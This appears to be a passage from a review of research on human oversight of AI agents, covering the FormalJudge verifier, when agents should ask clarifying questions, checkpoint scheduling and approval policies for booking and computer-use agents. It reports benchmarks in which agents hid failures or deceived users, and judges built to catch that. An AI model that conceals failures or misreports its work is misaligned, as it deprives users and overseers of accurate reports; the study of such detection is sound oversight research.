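In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and adds that, if they fly, the hotel must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel room from 15 March. FormalJudge checks this in four steps:

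1. A language model breaks the request into small factual questions, such as whether the trip includes a flight, what it costs and when the hotel booking starts.
2. The system finds the answers in the record of the agent's actions. It reads prices and dates directly where it can and asks a language model about the rest.
3. A language model writes the user's conditions as formulas in Dafny, a language for proving that programs meet their specifications.
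4. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions hold, combines the facts and the formulas into a verdict.

The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel booking starts a day too early, so the trip fails the check. This helps because the solver checks every condition, and an agent's confident explanation can't change the result.

The solver can only check the formula it receives, however, and the formula in this example doesn't match the request. The user wanted the hotel to start on the arrival day, but the formula requires only that it start on that day or later:

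if flying, then check-in date ≥ arrival date

The formula should use "=" instead of "≥". As written, it would accept a booking from 18 March, which would leave the traveller without a room for two nights. The solver would correctly prove that this booking satisfied the formula, even though the formula states the wrong rule.

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over ordinary model judges, but the gains varied greatly across three benchmarks. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, FormalJudge's accuracy was on average 28 percentage points higher at detecting agents that hid a failure and 16 points higher at recognising unsafe behaviour. On VitaBench, the benchmark closest to checking what a user asked for, the gain was about 9 points, with FormalJudge right 75% of the time, compared with 66% for the ordinary judge and 70% for a judge that wrote its own checking scripts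 in Python. A quarter of FormalJudge's verdicts on VitaBench were wrong even though a solver produced them.

The method did especially well with weak judges. A small model using FormalJudge detected deception by an agent about ten times its size with more than 90% accuracy. Feedback from the solver also helped agents correct themselves. Over three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 70.7% to 99.8% on the safety benchmark, but the much smaller Qwen-7B only from 30.8% to 49.4%.

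These scores mostly measure agreement with other models. For most comparisons, the reference answers came from a vote among three leading models, including the one used as the main judge. If those models misread a user's request in the same way, a judge that repeated the mistake would count as correct. The deception benchmark is more reliable because the researchers deliberately broke the agents' tools, so they knew which tasks the agents couldn't honestly complete.

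Zhou, Sheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the language models, which sometimes break down the user's intent wrongly or misread what the agent did. A stronger solver wouldn't fix either problem. The system could help the user catch some bad translations before the agent books anything by showing a case that the formula allows: "You land on 16 March and your hotel starts on 18 March. Is that acceptable?" The user could answer in a few seconds without knowing any formal logic.

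## When should each decision be put to the user?

A traveller can say before the agent starts work that the hotel booking must begin on the day they land, but can't choose between two hotels until the agent has found them. The value-of-information rule compares acting now with asking first. An agent can also ask later, when it knows more but has already done some of the work based on a guess.

### What a late answer is worth

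In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes as an agent works. They used 84 of Pu and colleagues' incomplete tasks. In some runs the agent had the full request, and in others it never received the missing information. In the rest, a user message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the same model needed with the full request. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the researchers controlled when the information arrived.

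The experiment consisted of 6,048 runs on three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (using tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software). Three models ran on all three benchmarks, and a fourth ran only on MCP-Atlas. The scores show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Full request | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
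| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Input, TheAgentCompany | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
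| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as those given the full request, while agents that learned it at 70% did no better than those that never learned it. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and without clarification the models produced JSON, which is meant for programs. When the clarification came at 10%, they produced a CSV file from the start. When it came at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

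Answers about missing inputs, such as where to find the data, lost value more gradually. This may be because agents can often find an input themselves, for example by listing the tables in a database. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through the task, but on MCP-Atlas most of its benefit had gone by 30%. An answer at that point recovered only about an eighth of the gap between no answer and the full request.

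The steep decline for goals didn't appear on the other benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal at 70% still raised the score from 0.46 to 0.81. Some of those tasks took a single action with full instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which flattens the curve. On TheAgentCompany, agents failed so often even with the full request that timing could make little difference. The advice to settle goals within the first few actions therefore rests mainly on MCP-Atlas, where the goal scores come from 18 model-task pairs.

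The paper's results contradict a stronger claim in its abstract, that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned a missing constraint 90% of the way through a task scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for those that never learned it. Of the 22 scores the paper reports for answers at 70% or 90%, across all benchmarks and kinds of information, twelve are above the score with no answer, four are equal to it and six are below. The clearest fall is for missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, from 0.33 with no answer to 0.25 with an answer at 90%.

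Late answers can do harm. In one office task, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures had to be in thousands. They tried to rescale what they had already written and sometimes introduced rounding errors. But an agent that discovers late that it misunderstood a rule should usually still ask, especially if it would otherwise deliver work that breaks the rule.

### A ceiling on the value of asking late

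Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the agent's commitment, meaning the share it has already done of the work that depends on the missing information. Suppose asking the lighting-shop owner at the start whether the site should take orders would save 60 minutes of rework. Once the agent has done a quarter of that work, the answer can save at most 0.75 × 60 = 45 minutes.

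The paper defines commitment slightly differently, as the share of actions taken so far that depend on the missing information. If the first action depends on the goal, commitment immediately reaches 100%, and learning the goal after that should be worthless. But agents on MCP-Atlas benefited greatly from learning it after an action or two. The bound makes more sense if C(t) is a share of the whole task. Gulati and colleagues also didn't measure commitment, so their experiment tests the general shape of the decline and not the formula.

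The bound counts committed work as lost, which is too pessimistic when the agent can redo it. An agent can rewrite a draft page in a few minutes, so it can ask about it late. But it can't recall an email, so it has to ask before sending one.

### When agents ask without being stopped

In a further 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, three models could ask a simulated user questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These sessions weren't entirely natural, because the instructions warned that the task might lack critical information and told the agent to ask for it.

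Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of the models asked at the best time. But their best time for asking about goals comes from results pooled across benchmarks, and early answers about goals didn't help on TheAgentCompany itself. Asking more often didn't bring more success either. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%.

All three models are now out of date, and training can make agents ask sooner. Huang and colleagues trained an agent with CLEAT, the method that measures how much each question helps, and it asked before answering 85.6% of vague requests in a test called IN3. When requests that were already complete are included, it correctly judged whether to ask 84% of the time. But IN3 measures whether an agent asks before it answers, so a good score doesn't show that the agent would notice missing information halfway through a long job.

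### What nobody can settle at the start

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that people often don't mention wishes that seem obvious to them. The agent can ask about these at the start because the user already knows the answers. For other decisions, neither the user nor the agent knows enough at that point to decide.

Some decisions depend on facts that the agent discovers only while working. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 software and database tasks with three to five gaps each. One task is to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". An agent has to search the database and its documentation to be sure that only a person can supply the definition.

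On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. If it had asked all its questions before starting work, it would probably have missed most of the gaps. But the researchers deliberately created gaps that emerge during the work, so everyday requests may contain more gaps that an agent could spot at the start.

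The agents weren't good at asking questions, even though they could explore. With full information, Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to find the gaps and ask about them, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models, and nearly half of its questions didn't address a real gap. It solved only 9.4% of the software tasks. The test was strict, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass, but the results still suggest that waiting to ask until a question arises is risky if the agent alone decides when one has arisen.

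Other decisions depend on options that don't exist yet. If a shop runs out of an ingredient, the user may want to choose the substitute, but an agent can't sensibly ask about substitutes for the whole shopping list in advance. It could ask at the start whether to replace missing items or leave them out, then ask which substitute to buy when something sells out.

People may also form a preference only when they see the options. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people reviewed agents' work on tasks such as booking a hotel. An agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants struggled to say whether that was a mistake. Asking them beforehand whether price or location mattered more wouldn't have helped much, because the answer depends on how much more the hotel costs and how much better its location is.

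### How often should the user check progress?

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (not the team behind the requirement tree) also built a model of when an agent should stop for the user to check its progress. They based it on the routine that most of the eight participants followed. These participants first checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

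The model looks for the checkpoints that minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. If the user last verified step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time is:

T(i, j) = check + P(no error) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + R(m − 1)]

Here m is any step from i + 1 to j, and R(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step k. The words in the formula stand for the time each activity takes. The program works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the best next checkpoint for every possible starting point.

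Suppose a task has 12 steps of ten seconds each and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. With an extra check after step 4, it has to redo only three, which takes 30 seconds. The extra check saves time overall if it takes less than 80 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 11, the early check saves no repeated work.

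In one experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, and most runs contained a planted error. Compared with a single check at the end, checkpoints chosen by the model reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but the checkpoints made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the checkpoints.

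Waiting for the agent made up 78% of these times. With checkpoints, participants spent more time confirming and less time diagnosing, so the main time saving came from the agent repeating less work. Someone who does other things while the agent works would gain less. The experiment didn't include a group that approved every step.

The simulated agents completed each step correctly 87.5% to 93% of the time, so a whole task went right only about a third of the time. More reliable agents need fewer checks. In a simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time, but only at the end when it was right 99% of the time.

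Even if each step is 99% reliable, about 15% of those 16-step runs would contain an error (1 − 0.99¹⁶). A check at the end is enough if the agent can redo the editing, but it comes too late if the agent has mistakenly paid for a flight. The model includes only time, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases. Zhou, Roy and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model, and studying checks that are mandatory before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

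The model also assumes that users recognise an error when they check, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command placed in front of them. Once a step passes, the model treats every earlier step as correct, which would be wrong in the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, where the problem lay in an earlier step.

### One business trip, eight decisions

Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a trip to a client meeting in Madrid. The table sorts eight decisions by when the facts become known, how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. The times are illustrative guesses, except for the 35 seconds for each of the last two prompts, which is close to the time people needed in Hossain and colleagues' study when they could see the evidence behind a request.

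| Decision | When the facts are known | If the agent gets it wrong | Where to settle it | User's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive the evening before or that morning | At the start | It searches for the wrong day, or the traveller misses the meeting | Opening question | 30 seconds |
| Direct flight or a cheaper one with a change | At the start | It has to repeat the search | Opening question | 30 seconds |
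| The most the trip may cost | Before any trip | The employee may have to pay the difference | Standing rule | 30 seconds |
| Who may receive passport details | Before any trip | Nobody can take the details back | Standing rule | 30 seconds |
| Which of three hotels to book | After the search | The traveller can cancel for free, if they notice in time | Prompt before booking | 60 seconds |
| Whether to buy this non-refundable flight | After the search | The employer loses the fare | Prompt before payment | 35 seconds |
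| Whether to email the client the arrival time | After the flight is booked | Nobody can recall the email | Prompt before sending | 35 seconds |
| Aisle or window seat | At the start | The traveller can change it for free | Stated assumption | 5 seconds |

The agent could ask about both the arrival time and the seat at the start, but it should ask only about the arrival time, because it needs that to search for the flight and the hotel. It can assume an aisle seat, say so in its summary and let the traveller change it.

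The agent needs to prompt the traveller before booking the flight, even though the traveller has already answered two questions about it, because the price and refund terms appear only after the search and the payment is final. The prompt should also show the arrival time, so that the traveller can notice if the agent misunderstood an earlier answer. Both standing rules set firm limits, so the agent can apply them without another prompt.

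The employee spends 255 seconds in total. On the next trip, the rules are already in place, so the total falls to 195 seconds.

Suppose instead that the employee approves every step and the agent takes 40 actions. Conventional prompts took a median of 16.3 seconds each in Hossain and colleagues' study, so 40 approvals would take about 11 minutes. With their consent ledger, at 33.2 seconds each, the approvals would take about 22 minutes. The employee would also see 40 prompts instead of three, with more opportunity for fatigue.

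The saving depends heavily on how many actions need approval. If searches run freely and the employee approves only ten actions, conventional prompts take 163 seconds, less than the mixed approach. In that case, the minute spent on opening questions is worthwhile only if it prevents mistakes. With prompts alone, the employee might not learn that the agent had assumed a morning arrival until it asked to pay for the flight, after it had planned the whole trip around the wrong day.

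### Systems that combine several stages

Companies already combine some of these stages, mostly to control what an agent is permitted to do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe several examples in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it required the user to watch, and it refused some high-risk tasks. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* explains that the company sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. An agent could search for shoes on its own, for example, but buying them required a safeguard.

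Other systems let users do more than allow or deny an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who can change the details or add context before the action runs. LangChain's software for building agents lets the user approve, edit or reject each tool call. In the Madrid example, the employee could correct the arrival time in the client email instead of rejecting the email and explaining the problem.

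OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, sets out a more detailed policy with three levels:

- The user takes over for a few steps, such as the last step of changing a password.
- The agent asks immediately before it deletes data, confirms a financial transaction or sends a message on the user's behalf.
- Permission in the original request is enough for actions such as uploading files or logging in to a site the user asked it to visit.

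Under this policy, the flight payment and the email to the client would each need a prompt, as in the table. The guide counts typing sensitive data into a form as sharing it, so the agent would also have to ask before entering passport details unless the employee had specifically approved that use in the request.

The guide also says "Do not ask early" and tells agents to complete as much of the task as possible before asking for confirmation. This is compatible with Gulati and colleagues' advice to check the goal within the first few actions, because the two concern different decisions. The employee can judge a payment best when the final price is on the screen, but should choose the day of arrival before the agent searches for flights. If the agent delayed both questions, it would do a lot of safe but useless work.

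A later version of OpenAI's guide demonstrates an agent that fills in a reservation and asks for approval before submitting it. The user can watch the browser, take control, hand it back or stop the agent.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, recommend five controls that cover more of the task. The agent should show its plan before consequential actions, ask before irreversible or ambiguous steps, let the user interrupt or take over, explain its actions, and prefer reversible actions. Low-risk browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or approval. These recommendations come from a review of existing research, and Chen and colleagues didn't test the five controls together.

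When an agent prefers reversible actions, its mistakes do less harm. If the agent saves the email to the client as a draft, the employee can read it when it suits them and the agent can continue with the hotel.

Bengio and colleagues also recommend graduated autonomy, in which agents that prove reliable need fewer approvals. This makes sense for frequent actions whose results someone checks. But hundreds of successful flight searches are little evidence that the agent will choose the right ticket to buy, and OpenAI's policy requires confirmation of payments whatever the agent's record. Singapore's government framework for AI agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, calls for human approval when an action is high-stakes or irreversible, when an agent behaves unusually, and when it reaches a limit the user has set. The trigger for unusual behaviour covers actions that nobody thought to list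 in a table beforehand, such as a travel-booking agent opening payroll files.
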